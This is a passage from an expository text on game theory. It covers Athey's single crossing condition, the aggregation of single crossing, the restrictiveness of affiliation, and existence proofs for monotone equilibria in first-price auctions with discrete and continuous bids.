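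Log-supermodular games generally don't satisfy Vives's condition. The same reasoning about ratios applies to many first-price auctions, where the payoff is the bidder's surplus times the probability of winning.

### Noisy signalling

Some two-player games satisfy neither set of assumptions. For example, an incumbent firm may know its own cost while a potential entrant does not. Because demand also fluctuates, the entrant sees only a noisy signal of the incumbent's output or price and must infer the cost from it. This signal is the entrant's type.

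Athey's Theorem 5 covers such games. *Suppose there are two players, their types are affiliated, and every combination of types is possible. The game satisfies the SCC if each player's payoff is supermodular in the player's own action and type, and has a weak form of single crossing both in the player's own action and the opponent's type and in the two players' actions.* The weak form means that if the gain from a higher action is positive, it doesn't become negative when the opponent's action or type rises.

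Against a monotone opponent, the gain Δ is then, roughly speaking, negative for opponent types below some level and positive above it. When the player's own type rises, affiliation multiplies the probability of each opponent type by a factor that rises with that type. The gains above the crossing level are therefore multiplied by at least as large a factor as the losses below it, so an average gain that was at least zero stays at least zero. Supermodularity in the player's own action and type can only raise this average.

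This argument does need affiliation. Suppose the gain is −1 against a low opponent type, −4 against a middle one and 3 against a high one. A player who gives these types probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 expects to gain 0.3. If a higher type of that player gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the opponent's type is higher on the whole, which would be enough for Theorem 3, but the expected gain falls to −0.3. Affiliation excludes this case because it requires the ratio of the new probability to the old never to fall as the opponent's type rises, and here the ratios are 0.6, 3 and 1.

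### When sums keep single crossing

Athey's theorems assume more than single crossing of the payoffs so that expected payoffs also satisfy single crossing. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, show how much more is necessary for sums.

Let A(t) and B(t) be the gains from a higher action in two states, each with single crossing in the type t. They satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity if, whenever A(t) < 0 < B(t) and t′ > t,

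−A(t)/B(t) ≥ −A(t′)/B(t′)

and if the same holds with A and B exchanged. Quah and Strulovici prove that αA + βB has single crossing for all nonnegative weights α and β if and only if A and B satisfy this condition.

We can read the ratio as betting odds. A player who loses from the higher action in state A and gains from it in state B wants that action if the odds of B against A are at least −A/B, the size of the loss divided by the gain. Signed-ratio monotonicity means a higher type never demands better odds than a lower type. If a higher type did, we could choose odds good enough for the lower type but not for the higher one, and single crossing would fail.

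In the three-type example, the low type demands odds of 3 to 4 and the middle type demands 3 to 1, so the ratio rises from 0.75 to 3 and the condition fails. Any ratio from 0.75 up to but not including 3, such as even odds, satisfies the low type but not the middle one. If we change the middle type's gain in state B from 1 to 4, both types demand 3 to 4, and the high type gains in both states. Single crossing then holds for all weights, although the gain in state B still falls from 4 to 1 between the middle and high types. Increasing differences are therefore sufficient for single crossing but not necessary.

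The same result holds for any number of states if every pair satisfies the condition. In a game with several opponents, a state is a list of types, and the condition would be very strong if it had to hold for every pair of lists. Quah and Strulovici therefore give a second theorem that compares only lists in which every type in one is at least as high as in the other. But this theorem also requires Δ to have single crossing in all the types together, and signed-ratio monotonicity to hold in each opponent's type as well as the player's own. It covers affiliated types, because multiplying Δ by a log-supermodular density preserves these conditions. The conditions hold when Δ rises with every type, as in Theorem 3. The theorem also implies that integration preserves log-supermodularity, which is the main step in Theorem 4.

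It also applies to games that Athey's theorems don't cover. Quah and Strulovici consider risk-averse firms that set prices and privately observe signals of demand. If the firms were risk-neutral, log-supermodular profits would be enough for the SCC, but applying a utility function to profits can destroy log-supermodularity. Under logarithmic utility the SCC still holds, because the logarithm of a log-supermodular profit has increasing differences. For other utility functions, their conditions depend on relative risk aversion, which measures a firm's aversion to gambles over a given proportion of its profit and equals 1 under logarithmic utility. It must fall as profit rises and stay on one side of 1. If it is at most 1, demand must respond more strongly to each rival's price as the firm's own signal rises and, with more than two firms, as the other rivals' prices rise. If it is at least 1,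 the response must weaken instead.

Signed-ratio monotonicity is closely related to older ideas. Choi and Smith (2017) show that Quah and Strulovici's assumption is equivalent to total positivity of order two, a property that Samuel Karlin studied in statistics. Two variables with a joint density are affiliated exactly when the density has this property. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, connect signed-ratio monotonicity to risk aversion. If all types rank a set of sure outcomes in the same way, the utility differences satisfy it exactly when higher types are at least as risk-averse as lower types. The two are connected because the ratio of a possible loss to a possible gain determines whether someone accepts a gamble.

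Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, look for utility functions that satisfy a stronger condition. For any two lotteries over outcomes, the sign of the difference in expected utility must change at most once, in either direction, as the type rises. They consider all lotteries because an action in a game often leads to a lottery, and it may be hard to say in advance which lotteries can arise in equilibrium. A utility function can satisfy the condition for sure outcomes and still fail it for lotteries. In their example, types θ lie between −1 and 1, and three outcomes are worth 0, θ² + 1/2 and 2. All types rank these outcomes in the same way. But an even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 1, so types near −1 and near 1 prefer the middle outcome for sure, while types near 0 prefer the gamble.

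Kartik and colleagues prove that single crossing holds for all lotteries if and only if the utility of outcome a to type θ has the form

u(a, θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ)

where f₁ and f₂ each change sign at most once and, roughly, their ratio moves in one direction as θ rises. If there is a lowest and a highest type, this means that, after rescaling, every type's utility is a weighted average of the utilities of those two types, and the weight on the highest type's utility never falls as θ rises. The condition is demanding. If utility falls with the distance between the outcome and the type's ideal point, raised to some power, the only power that works is 2.

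A risk-neutral bidder with a private value fits this form, because the utility is the value times the probability of winning, minus the expected payment. This makes single crossing easy to establish for such bidders when their types are independent. But Kartik and colleagues compare two types facing the same pair of lotteries. When types are correlated, the same bid gives different types different lotteries, so their theorem doesn't remove the need for a condition on beliefs.

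### How restrictive affiliation is

In *Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models*, Luciano de Castro argues that affiliation requires much more than the idea usually used to motivate it, which is that a high type for one player makes high types for the others more likely. He compares seven definitions of positive dependence from statistics and proves that affiliation is the strongest and positive correlation the weakest. Theorem 3 with two players needs only one of the definitions in between, that a higher type for one player never lowers the probability that the other's type is above any given level.

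De Castro also proves that the continuous densities that are not affiliated form an open and dense set. An arbitrarily small change can therefore destroy affiliation, and a density that is not affiliated stays that way under any sufficiently small change. On its own, this is a weak objection to assuming affiliation. Affiliation must hold even for types arbitrarily close together, so a tiny ripple in the density can break it while barely changing anyone's expected payoff.

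More seriously, affiliation may fail in the situations meant to justify it. Bidders for drilling rights estimate several things, such as the amount of oil and its quality. De Castro shows that even if their estimates of each are affiliated, the resulting values for the rights need not be.

For example, suppose the amount of oil adds 0 or 1 to both bidders' values, and each bidder's own technology independently adds 0 or 3, with all combinations equally likely. Each bidder's value is then 0, 1, 3 or 4. A bidder with a value of 1 knows that there is a lot of oil, so the rival's value is 1 or 4, or 2.5 on average. A bidder with a value of 3 knows that there is little oil, so the rival's value is 0 or 3, or 1.5 on average. The two bidders' values are positively correlated, but a bidder whose value is 3 expects a weaker rival than a bidder whose value is 1 does.

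In this example, the values are independent once we know how much oil there is. So conditional independence, another common justification for affiliation, doesn't imply it either. Each player's type must also be affiliated with the common factor. De Castro notes that if a type is the common factor plus an independent error, types are affiliated only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, which is a strong form of having a single peak. An error of 0 or 3 has two peaks, so it fails this condition. If the bidders know the amount of oil, though, this is no longer a problem, because we can analyse the auction separately for each amount, with independent types.

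The SCC can still hold when types are not affiliated, since affiliation is only a sufficient condition. But de Castro finds that first-price auctions may have no monotone equilibrium under forms of positive dependence only slightly weaker than affiliation.

In *Correlation of Types in Bayesian Games* (2012), de Castro splits a player's type into two parts, the player's preferences and the player's beliefs about others, whereas most models use a single number for both. He then assumes a condition he calls richness, which requires every set of types with positive probability to contain two types that hold the same beliefs, one strictly higher than the other. Independent types satisfy richness, since all types of a player then hold the same beliefs. The triangle game of Radner and Rosenthal doesn't, because every type of player 1 has a different belief about player 2.

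Richness helps because two types with the same beliefs average with the same weights, as under independence. If the higher type gains strictly more from higher actions, the two types can't both be indifferent between the same two actions. De Castro uses this to show that, under suitable conditions on payoffs, every best response is pure, even to opponents who use mixed strategies, so every equilibrium is pure. He also proves that pure equilibria exist in a broad class of multi-unit auctions with private values and correlated types.

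This generality comes with a weaker notion of monotonicity. The equilibrium strategies in those auctions are increasing in a special order on types, which may differ from the usual order on values. Bids could therefore rise with value among types that share a belief, while a higher-value type could still bid less than a lower-value type with a different belief.

De Castro studies when higher types bid more by using grid distributions, whose density is constant on each square of a grid. The matching game above has a grid distribution with four squares. All types in the same interval hold the same beliefs, so grid distributions satisfy richness, and they can approximate any distribution. For symmetric first-price auctions with these distributions, he gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a symmetric monotone equilibrium. With two bidders, the number of steps a computer needs to check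 these conditions grows only with the square of the number of intervals. *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* presents a method for testing affiliation in bidding data that is also based on these distributions.

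## Athey's existence proof for games with finitely many actions

Under the SCC, each player has a monotone best response to monotone opponents, but an equilibrium requires all the players' strategies to be best responses to each other. Athey's Theorem 1 shows that a game satisfying the SCC has a monotone equilibrium if each player has finitely many actions, the types have a bounded joint density, and expected payoffs exist and are finite. The proof represents each strategy by a short list of numbers and then applies a fixed-point theorem to the lists.

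### Strategies as lists of jump points

Let a player's actions be A₀ < A₁ < … < A_M. A monotone strategy is then a step function of the type. Its jump point x_m is the type at which the strategy first reaches A_m or a higher action, so types between x_m and x_{m+1} choose A_m.

For example, suppose a bidder with a value between 0 and 1 can bid 0, 1/4 or 1/2. The list (0.3, 0.8) describes a bidder who bids 0 for values below 0.3, 1/4 for values between 0.3 and 0.8, and 1/2 for higher values. A bidder with the list (0.5, 0.5) skips 1/4, and one with the list (0.3, 1) essentially never bids 1/2.

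If types lie between 0 and 1, a list of numbers describes a monotone strategy whenever

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_M ≤ 1

With two jump points, these lists fill a triangle. In general they form a set that is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The set is also convex, because any weighted average of two lists in ascending order is also in ascending order. Combining all the players' lists gives another compact convex set. With three players and ten actions each, a point in this set consists of 27 numbers.

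Averaging two strategies' lists is different from averaging their actions. If one strategy moves from A₀ to A₁ at type 0.2 and another at 0.6, averaging their lists gives a strategy that moves at 0.4. Averaging their actions would give types between 0.2 and 0.6 an action halfway between A₀ and A₁, which might not exist.

A list of jump points doesn't specify which action a player takes when their type is exactly at a jump point. But those types have probability zero, so the choice doesn't affect the opponents' expected payoffs.

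### An example with one jump point

Suppose two risk-neutral bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and can bid only 0 or 1/4. A coin decides ties. If the rival switches to the higher bid at x, a bid of 0 wins with probability x/2 and a bid of 1/4 wins with probability (1 + x)/2. A bidder with value v is indifferent when

v · x/2 = (v − 1/4)(1 + x)/2

which gives v = (1 + x)/4. This is the bidder's best jump point in response to x. It rises from 1/4 when x is 0 to 1/2 when x is 1, and it equals x when x is 1/3. If both bidders switch at 1/3, each is therefore using a best response to the other.

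In this game the best response is a single continuous function, so its graph must cross the diagonal. In other games a player may be indifferent between actions over a range of types and so have many optimal lists. We then need a fixed-point theorem for functions whose values are sets.

### Kakutani's fixed-point theorem

Shizuo Kakutani proved the theorem in 1941. *Let K be a nonempty, compact, convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and let Γ assign to each point X of K a nonempty convex subset Γ(X) of K. If Γ has a closed graph, some X belongs to Γ(X).*

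A closed graph means that limits of best responses are best responses to the limit. That is, if Xᵏ converges to X, Yᵏ converges to Y, and each Yᵏ belongs to Γ(Xᵏ), then Y belongs to Γ(X).

Without convexity, the graph of Γ could pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. For example, let K be the interval from 0 to 1, and let Γ(X) be {1} for X below 1/2, {0} for X above 1/2 and {0, 1} at 1/2. The graph is closed, but no X belongs to Γ(X). Convexity would require Γ(1/2) to include everything between 0 and 1, so 1/2 would be a fixed point.

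In Athey's proof, X contains every player's list of jump points. Γ(X) is the set of all Y in which each player's list describes an optimal strategy against the opponents' lists in X. At a fixed point, every player's list is optimal against the others, so an equilibrium exists if Γ satisfies Kakutani's conditions.

Γ(X) is nonempty. Every type has a best action because there are finitely many actions. The opponents' strategies are monotone because X can only describe monotone strategies. The SCC therefore gives the player a monotone best response, which can be described by a list of jump points.

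### Why the optimal lists form a convex set

Consider a player with three actions, low, middle and high, and the following best actions:

| Type | Best actions |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | low |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | low, middle, high |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | middle, high |
| Above 0.8 | high |

One optimal strategy jumps from low to high at 0.2, so its list is (0.2, 0.2). Another moves to middle at 0.6 and to high at 0.8, so its list is (0.6, 0.8). The average of the two lists is (0.4, 0.5), under which type 0.45 chooses middle. This type chooses high under the first strategy and low under the second, but middle is also among its best actions, so the average is optimal too.

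Athey's Lemma 2 shows that a weighted average of two optimal lists for the same player is always optimal. Let w and y be the two lists, and let z be a weighted average of them. Take a type t strictly inside the interval to which z assigns the action A_m. We have to show that A_m is a best action for t.

Suppose first that w and y also each assign A_m to an interval of types. The endpoints of z's interval are averages of the endpoints of these two intervals, so t lies between a type from one and a type from the other. A_m is a best action for both of those types. Now take any best action for t. If it is above A_m, we compare t with the higher of the two types. By the strong set order, the smaller action, A_m, is then also best for t. If it is below A_m, we compare t with the lower type, and by the same order the larger action, again A_m, is best for t.

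Suppose that w skips A_m, jumping past it at a type c, while y assigns it to an interval. If t is in y's interval, A_m is already a best action for t. Otherwise t lies between c and that interval. If t is above c, then w assigns t an action above A_m, while A_m is a best action for the higher types in y's interval. By the strong set order, A_m must be best for t too. The same argument works in reverse if t is below c. If both w and y skip A_m, so does z.

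In the example, convexity would fail if only low and high were best for types between 0.2 and 0.6. Both original lists would still be optimal, but their average would give type 0.45 the middle action, which would no longer be best. Single crossing rules this out because if type 0.45 strictly preferred high to middle, type 0.7 would have to as well, but middle is a best action for type 0.7.

Convexity therefore requires more than the existence of a monotone best response, although Reny later proved an existence theorem that does not need it.

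### Continuity and the end of the proof

It remains to show that Γ has a closed graph, and this step relies on types being atomless. If an opponent's jump point moves from 0.40 to 0.41, the opponent's action changes only for types between those two numbers. The probability of these types shrinks to zero as the two numbers get closer, so a player's interim payoff from any given action is continuous in the opponents' jump points. This is true even if payoffs jump when an action changes, as they do in an auction, because the available actions stay fixed while the jump points move.

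Now suppose that Xᵏ converges to X and that Yᵏ, a best response to Xᵏ, converges to Y. Suppose also that a type t is not a jump point of the player's list in Y, and that Y assigns it the action A_m. For large enough k, Yᵏ also assigns A_m to t. A_m is then at least as good for t as every other action against Xᵏ, and by continuity against X too. This holds for every type except the finitely many jump points, so Y is a best response to X.

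Kakutani's theorem now supplies a fixed point. Any monotone strategies with those jump points form an equilibrium, which proves Theorem 1.

### An auction with bids on a grid

Theorem 1 covers auctions in which bids must be multiples of some unit, provided the SCC holds. We can find an equilibrium explicitly when two risk-neutral bidders have independent values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, bids are multiples of d, and a coin toss breaks ties.

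Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in which identical bidders use the same strategy. But in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024), Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues adapt Athey's proof to show that a symmetric monotone equilibrium exists when values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. We can therefore look for one list of jump points that is optimal for each bidder when the other uses it too.

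Let x_k be the value at which a bidder moves from (k − 1)d to kd, and let x₀ = 0. A bid of kd beats any rival with a value below x_k and ties with one whose value is between x_k and x_{k+1}. It therefore wins with probability

x_k + (x_{k+1} − x_k)/2 = (x_k + x_{k+1})/2

A bidder with value x_k must be indifferent between (k − 1)d and kd. After multiplying both sides by 2, this condition is

(x_k − (k − 1)d)(x_{k−1} + x_k) = (x_k − kd)(x_k + x_{k+1})

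Expanding both sides and cancelling x_k² leaves

x_{k−1}x_k − (k − 1)d(x_{k−1} + x_k) = x_k x_{k+1} − kd(x_k + x_{k+1})

The left side is the same expression as the right side with k lowered by one, so the expression has the same value for every k. At k = 0 it is zero, because x₀ = 0. It must therefore be zero throughout, which means that x_k x_{k+1} = kd(x_k + x_{k+1}). Dividing by kd·x_k x_{k+1} gives, for k ≥ 1,

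1/x_k + 1/x_{k+1} = 1/(kd)

We set the point after the last jump to 1 and work downwards. If the bids are 0, 1/4 and 1/2, then d = 1/4 and x₃ = 1. The equation for k = 2 is 1/x₂ + 1 = 2, so x₂ = 1. The equation for k = 1 is 1/x₁ + 1 = 4, so x₁ = 1/3. Only a bidder with a value of exactly 1 is willing to bid 1/2, and the equilibrium is otherwise the same as when the only bids are 0 and 1/4.

We can check the indifference at 1/3 by hand. A bid of 0 wins with probability 1/6 and leaves a surplus of 1/3, for an expected payoff of 1/18. A bid of 1/4 wins with probability 2/3 and leaves a surplus of 1/12, which also gives 1/18.

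With bids of 0, 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2, the same steps give jump points of 3/17, 3/7, 3/5 and 1:

| Bid | Values that choose it | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3/17 (0.18) | 0.09 |
| 1/8 | 3/17 to 3/7 (0.43) | 0.30 |
| 1/4 | 3/7 to 3/5 (0.60) | 0.51 |
| 3/8 | 3/5 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | only 1 | 1 |

We have only compared neighbouring bids so far, but single crossing extends the comparison to all bids in the table. A higher bid wins more often, so the gain from raising the bid by one step rises with the bidder's value. A bidder with a value between x_k and x_{k+1} therefore gains from every step until the bid reaches kd and loses from every step after that. Bids above 1/2 are not worth making, since 1/2 already wins for certain.

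Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, extend the formula for the winning probability to n bidders with values drawn from any continuous distribution F. A bid chosen by values between x and y wins with probability

(1/n) [F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ + F(x)ⁿ⁻²F(y) + … + F(y)ⁿ⁻¹]

which for two bidders with uniform values is again the average of x and y. They also note that, under uniform values, a bidder with the highest value always earns 1/n in equilibrium. In our example, bidding 3/8 gives this bidder 5/8 × 4/5 = 1/2, and bidding 1/2 gives the same.

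In 1989, Michael Chwe had already described an equilibrium for uniform values and evenly spaced bids. Most other distributions have no such formula, and Kakutani's theorem does not show how to find the fixed point, so computing an equilibrium requires numerical methods.

### What atoms can do

When a type has positive probability, moving a jump point past it changes the opponents' payoffs abruptly. The closed-graph argument then fails, and there may be no pure equilibrium.

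Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with two bidders whose values are independently 0 with probability of about 0.76 and 1 otherwise. Bids are multiples of 1/12, and a coin decides ties. A bidder with value 0 bids 0 in any equilibrium, so the question is what a bidder with value 1 does. The table shows this bidder's expected payoff for different bids of a rival who also has value 1:

| Rival's bid | Payoff from 1/12 | Payoff from 2/12 | Payoff from 3/12 | Payoff from 4/12 |
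|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.808 | **0.833** | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 2/12 | 0.699 | 0.734 | **0.750** | 0.667 |
| 3/12 | **0.699** | 0.636 | 0.661 | 0.667 |

If the rival bids less than 3/12, the best reply is to bid one unit more. If the rival bids 3/12, winning for certain would take a bid of 4/12, and it is better to bid 1/12 and win only if the rival's value is 0. The best replies therefore cycle from 1/12 to 2/12 to 3/12 and back to 1/12. The best reply to a bid of 0, or to any bid above 3/12, is also 1/12, so no two bids are best replies to each other. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, even though it satisfies the SCC. For every pair of pure strategies, some bidder can gain at least 1/72 by deviating.

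The problem is that all bidders with value 1 must make the same bid. If their values were spread over a short range near 1, bidders with slightly different values could make different bids, in roughly the proportions a mixed equilibrium requires. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues establish a general correspondence of this kind between approximate mixed equilibria of auctions with discrete values and approximate pure equilibria of auctions with continuous values.

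Atoms don't always rule out pure equilibria. *The importance of being discrete* (2020) studies auctions with whole-number bids and values. With two bidders, uniformly distributed values and no ties, there are exactly two symmetric equilibria. Bidders bid half their value, rounded down in one equilibrium and up in the other.

Athey also notes that Theorem 1 allows atoms at the lower end of a player's type distribution if the player always chooses the lowest action for a range of types starting at the bottom. Jump points then stay away from the lowest types, and payoffs remain continuous near them.

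### Best responses that fall

If all of a player's best responses decrease with type, no list of jump points describes any of them, so Γ(X) is empty and Kakutani's theorem does not apply. This happens to player 2 in the matching-pennies game on the triangle. Reversing the order of player 2's actions doesn't help, because player 1's best response then decreases with type.

Athey's 1997 working paper extends the proof to some games in which best responses are not monotone. It measures a strategy's complexity by the number of times the strategy switches between rising and falling. A pure equilibrium can exist if we can find a limit on this number for each player such that the player's best responses stay within the limit whenever the opponents' strategies stay within theirs. We could then describe each strategy by a list of jump points as before, but the list would be longer.

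The difficulty is showing that the set of best responses is convex. Suppose a player has two actions, low and high, and can use any strategy that starts low, changes to high and then returns to low. The player is indifferent between the actions for types from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, and strictly prefers low for all others. Playing high only from 0.2 to 0.4 is optimal, and so is playing high only from 0.6 to 0.8. We can describe each strategy by the two types at which the action changes, which gives the lists (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8). But the average of these lists, (0.4, 0.6), makes the player choose high where low is strictly better.

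Athey therefore assumes in this extension that almost every type has a unique best action. Any two optimal strategies then agree except on a set of types with probability zero, so this problem cannot arise. The assumption is much stronger than what Theorem 1 requires. It excludes, for example, a bidder who is indifferent between several bids that never win. The triangle game fails even the broader condition on complexity because, roughly, player 1 wants to copy player 2's pattern, while player 2 wants to reverse player 1's.

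## From finite action sets to a continuum, and to auctions with ties

Theorem 1 covers games with finitely many actions, but most models of auctions and pricing let players choose any number in an interval. A list of jump points can't describe every monotone strategy in such a game, because a strategy may rise continuously. Athey therefore solves the game on finer and finer grids of actions and takes a limit. Theorem 2 gives conditions for this to work. *Suppose each player's actions form an interval, payoffs are continuous in the actions, and the game has a monotone equilibrium whenever we allow only finitely many of the actions. Then the game with all the actions has a monotone equilibrium too.* If the SCC holds, Theorem 1 gives the equilibria on the grids, so the game has a monotone equilibrium when payoffs are continuous.

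### Why monotone strategies have limits

Divide each player's interval of actions into 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000, and so on. Let sⁿ be a monotone equilibrium on the n-th grid. The proof needs these strategies to settle down as the grid gets finer, and Helly's selection theorem ensures that some of them do. *Every sequence of nondecreasing functions that stay between two fixed bounds has a subsequence that converges at every point to a nondecreasing function.*

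Any sequence of monotone strategies with bounded actions has a subsequence that converges at every type. Some subsequence converges at every rational type, because there are only countably many rational numbers and the actions are bounded. At any other type, monotonicity keeps the action between the actions of nearby rational types, so convergence can fail only where the limit jumps. A monotone function has at most countably many jumps, so a further subsequence converges at those types too.

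Now take a type t of player i whose grid actions sᵢⁿ(t) converge to b. For any other action a, choose grid actions aⁿ that converge to a. Since sⁿ is an equilibrium on its grid,

Uᵢ(sᵢⁿ(t), t; s₋ᵢⁿ) ≥ Uᵢ(aⁿ, t; s₋ᵢⁿ)

For any given types of the opponents, all the actions in this comparison converge. The payoffs are continuous, so they converge too, and so do their expectations. In the limit, b is at least as good as a, so the limit strategies form an equilibrium.

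Without monotonicity, a sequence of pure strategies may have no subsequence that converges at almost every type. Suppose the n-th strategy divides the types between 0 and 1 into 2ⁿ equal slices and alternates between a low and a high action. Any two of these strategies differ on half of all types, so no subsequence converges at almost every type. As the slices get thinner, the strategies approach a coin toss between the two actions, which is not a pure strategy. The Khan and Sun counterexamples have the same difficulty. With finitely many actions, those games have a pure equilibrium by purification, but with a continuum of actions they have none.

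### The grid auction in the limit

Payoffs in a first-price auction are not continuous, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it. But we can follow the auction with two bidders and uniform values to its limit by hand. When bids are multiples of d, the values between x_k and x_{k+1} bid kd, and the jump points satisfy

1/x_k + 1/x_{k+1} = 1/(kd)

This means that the harmonic mean of x_k and x_{k+1} is 2kd, so 2kd lies between them. A bidder with value 2kd can therefore bid exactly half of it, as in the continuum equilibrium. The same holds for the neighbouring bids, so x_k is at least 2(k − 1)d and x_{k+1} is at most 2(k + 1)d. Everyone who bids kd thus has a value between 2(k − 1)d and 2(k + 1)d, which puts each bid within one grid step of half the bidder's value.

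The table shows the value at which a bidder moves up to a given bid:

| Bid | Steps of 1/8 | Steps of 1/16 | Steps of 1/64 | Any bid allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3/8 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strategies converge even though bidders use neighbouring bids very unevenly. With bids in steps of 1/100, bidders with values from 0.961 to 1 bid 0.49, those with values from 0.922 to 0.959 bid 0.47, and only those with values between 0.959 and 0.961 bid 0.48.

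*A Note on Discrete Bid First-Price Auction with General Value Distribution* (Cai, Wurman and Gong, 2010) proves convergence for other value distributions, under some conditions. Convergence is less reliable when values are discrete as well as bids. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020) find it for first-price auctions with two bidders and an even number of values, but they also find auctions whose predicted outcome changes abruptly when values and bids become discrete.

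### How ties can break the limit

In an auction, a bidder's payoff jumps when the bid overtakes a rival's. The interim payoff is still continuous at a bid b if rivals bid b with probability zero, because a small change in the bid then affects the outcome with only a small probability. It jumps at b if a rival's strategy has a mass point there, meaning that the rival bids b with positive probability. On a grid, every bid in regular use is a mass point, but this causes no problem because the available bids stay fixed. A problem can arise as the grid becomes finer, if two bidders share a mass point in the limit.

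Suppose that on a grid with step d, bidder 1 bids 0.3 for all values between 0.6 and 0.7, and bidder 2 bids 0.3 − d for the same values. When both values are in this range, bidder 1 wins. As d shrinks, both bids converge to 0.3, and in the limit a coin toss decides the winner. With a value of 0.65, bidder 1 earns 0.35 when this happens on any grid, but only 0.175 on average in the limit. Bidder 1 would then rather bid slightly more than 0.3, so the limit strategies are not an equilibrium. Athey cites an example by Fullerton and McAfee of a game with a pure equilibrium for every finite set of actions but none for the continuum.

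In the auction above, though, the strategies are not an equilibrium on a fine grid either. Bidder 2 could bid 0.3 + d and beat all of bidder 1's types in the range while paying only 2d more. Athey uses this observation in a proof by contradiction.

Suppose two bidders both bid b with positive probability in the limit. On a fine enough grid, almost all of the types that bid b in the limit bid between b − ε and b + ε. A type that makes the lowest bid in this window at best ties with the rival's bids there. By bidding b + ε instead, it would beat almost all of them and pay at most 2ε more. As ε shrinks, the extra payment goes to zero, but the probability that the rival bids in the window does not. For example, suppose a rival bids between 0.299 and 0.301 with probability 0.1. A bidder with value 0.6 who raises their bid from 0.299 to 0.301 pays at most 0.002 more. Their probability of winning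 rises by at least 0.05, and each extra win yields a surplus of 0.299, so the expected gain from winning more often is at least about 0.015.

So almost no type makes the lowest bid in the window. The next bid up is then the lowest in use, and the same reasoning applies to it. Repeating the step shows that almost no type bids anywhere in the window, which contradicts the assumption that these types' bids converge to b.

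A mass point that belongs to only one bidder doesn't matter. A rival who made the same bid would face a jump in payoff, but by monotonicity at most one type of each rival makes that bid. Each bidder has at most countably many mass points, so the affected types have probability zero. An equilibrium only requires almost every type to choose a best action.

### When bidders want to win more often

The argument assumes that a bidder benefits from winning more often, which may not be true if the bidder's current bid never wins. Suppose a rival never bids below 0.5, and a bidder with value 0.3 bids one grid step below 0.5. This bid is optimal on every grid because it never wins. As the grid gets finer, the bid converges to 0.5, where the bidder sometimes wins a tie and takes a loss of 0.2. Raising the bid would only increase the expected loss, so the contradiction above doesn't arise.

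Athey's Lemma 4 avoids this problem by selecting particular equilibria on the grids. It first requires a small fraction of each player's types, the lowest ones, to stay out of the auction. Every bid then wins with positive probability, so bidders choose only bids that they expect not to lose money on when they win. As the fraction shrinks to zero, the equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original grid game in which bidders also expect not to lose money when they win.

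Winning can also lower a bidder's estimate of the object's value. In an auction of drilling rights, a bidder who wins with a low bid learns that every rival had a low estimate. Assumption A3 limits this effect. When the opponents use monotone strategies, a bidder's expected gain from winning, given a win with bid a′, must strictly rise with the bidder's type and never fall as a′ rises. A bidder who moves to the top of the window wins against rivals with higher estimates than before, which raises the object's expected value. A3 holds automatically for private values. In first-price auctions with interdependent values, it follows from affiliation if the gain from winning rises with all the types.

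Assumption A2 collects more routine conditions. Every combination of types must be possible, and payoffs to winners and losers must be bounded and continuous. Staying out must give a payoff of zero, and the highest bids must be too high for anyone to want to make. The gain from winning must fall as the bid rises, and it must rise with the bidder's type at least at some fixed rate.

Theorem 6 shows that *if bidders can stay out or choose any bid in an interval, and the auction satisfies the SCC, A2 and A3, it has a monotone equilibrium.* As in Theorem 1, types must have a bounded joint density. Bidders may differ in their preferences, their type distributions and the reserve prices they face.

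Athey concludes that the continuum is a good model of auctions with small bid increments. The proof partly supports this. It shows that the selected equilibria on fine grids lie close to some equilibrium of the continuum auction, but not that every equilibrium of the continuum auction has a grid equilibrium nearby.

### Which auctions and pricing games qualify

Theorem 7 identifies games that satisfy both the SCC and A3. It uses five descriptions of values and beliefs:

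- Independent private values: each type is the player's own value or cost, and types are independent.
- Affiliated private values: the same, except that types are affiliated.
- Positive interdependence: types are independent, but a player's payoff from winning rises with the others' types. It is also supermodular in the player's own action and type, and in the player's own type and each rival's type. A risk-neutral bidder whose value is a weighted average of all the types is an example.
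- Conditionally independent common values: the object is worth the same to everyone, and each bidder sees that value plus an independent error.
- General affiliated values: types are affiliated, and a player's payoff from winning rises with all the types and is supermodular in the player's own action and each type.

Let V be a bidder's utility from money, with V(0) = 0. Athey calls a bidder "not too risk-loving" if ln V is concave. Each row of the table is sufficient on its own if A2 holds.

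| Game | Values and beliefs | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Affiliated private values | Not too risk-loving |
| | Positive interdependence | None |
| | Conditionally independent common values | Risk-neutral or risk-averse |
| | General affiliated values | Only two bidders |
| Auction of several units, with winners paying their own bids | Independent private values | One unit per bidder; not too risk-loving |
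| All-pay auction | Independent private values | Risk-neutral or risk-averse |
| | Positive interdependence | None |
| Price competition in which the cheapest firm serves the whole market | Affiliated private values | Demand falls with price |
| | Positive interdependence | Demand falls with price |
| | Conditionally independent common values | Demand falls with price |
| | General affiliated values | Demand falls with price; only two firms |
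| Price competition in which some customers buy from the cheapest firm and others are captive | Independent private values | None |
| | Positive interdependence | None |

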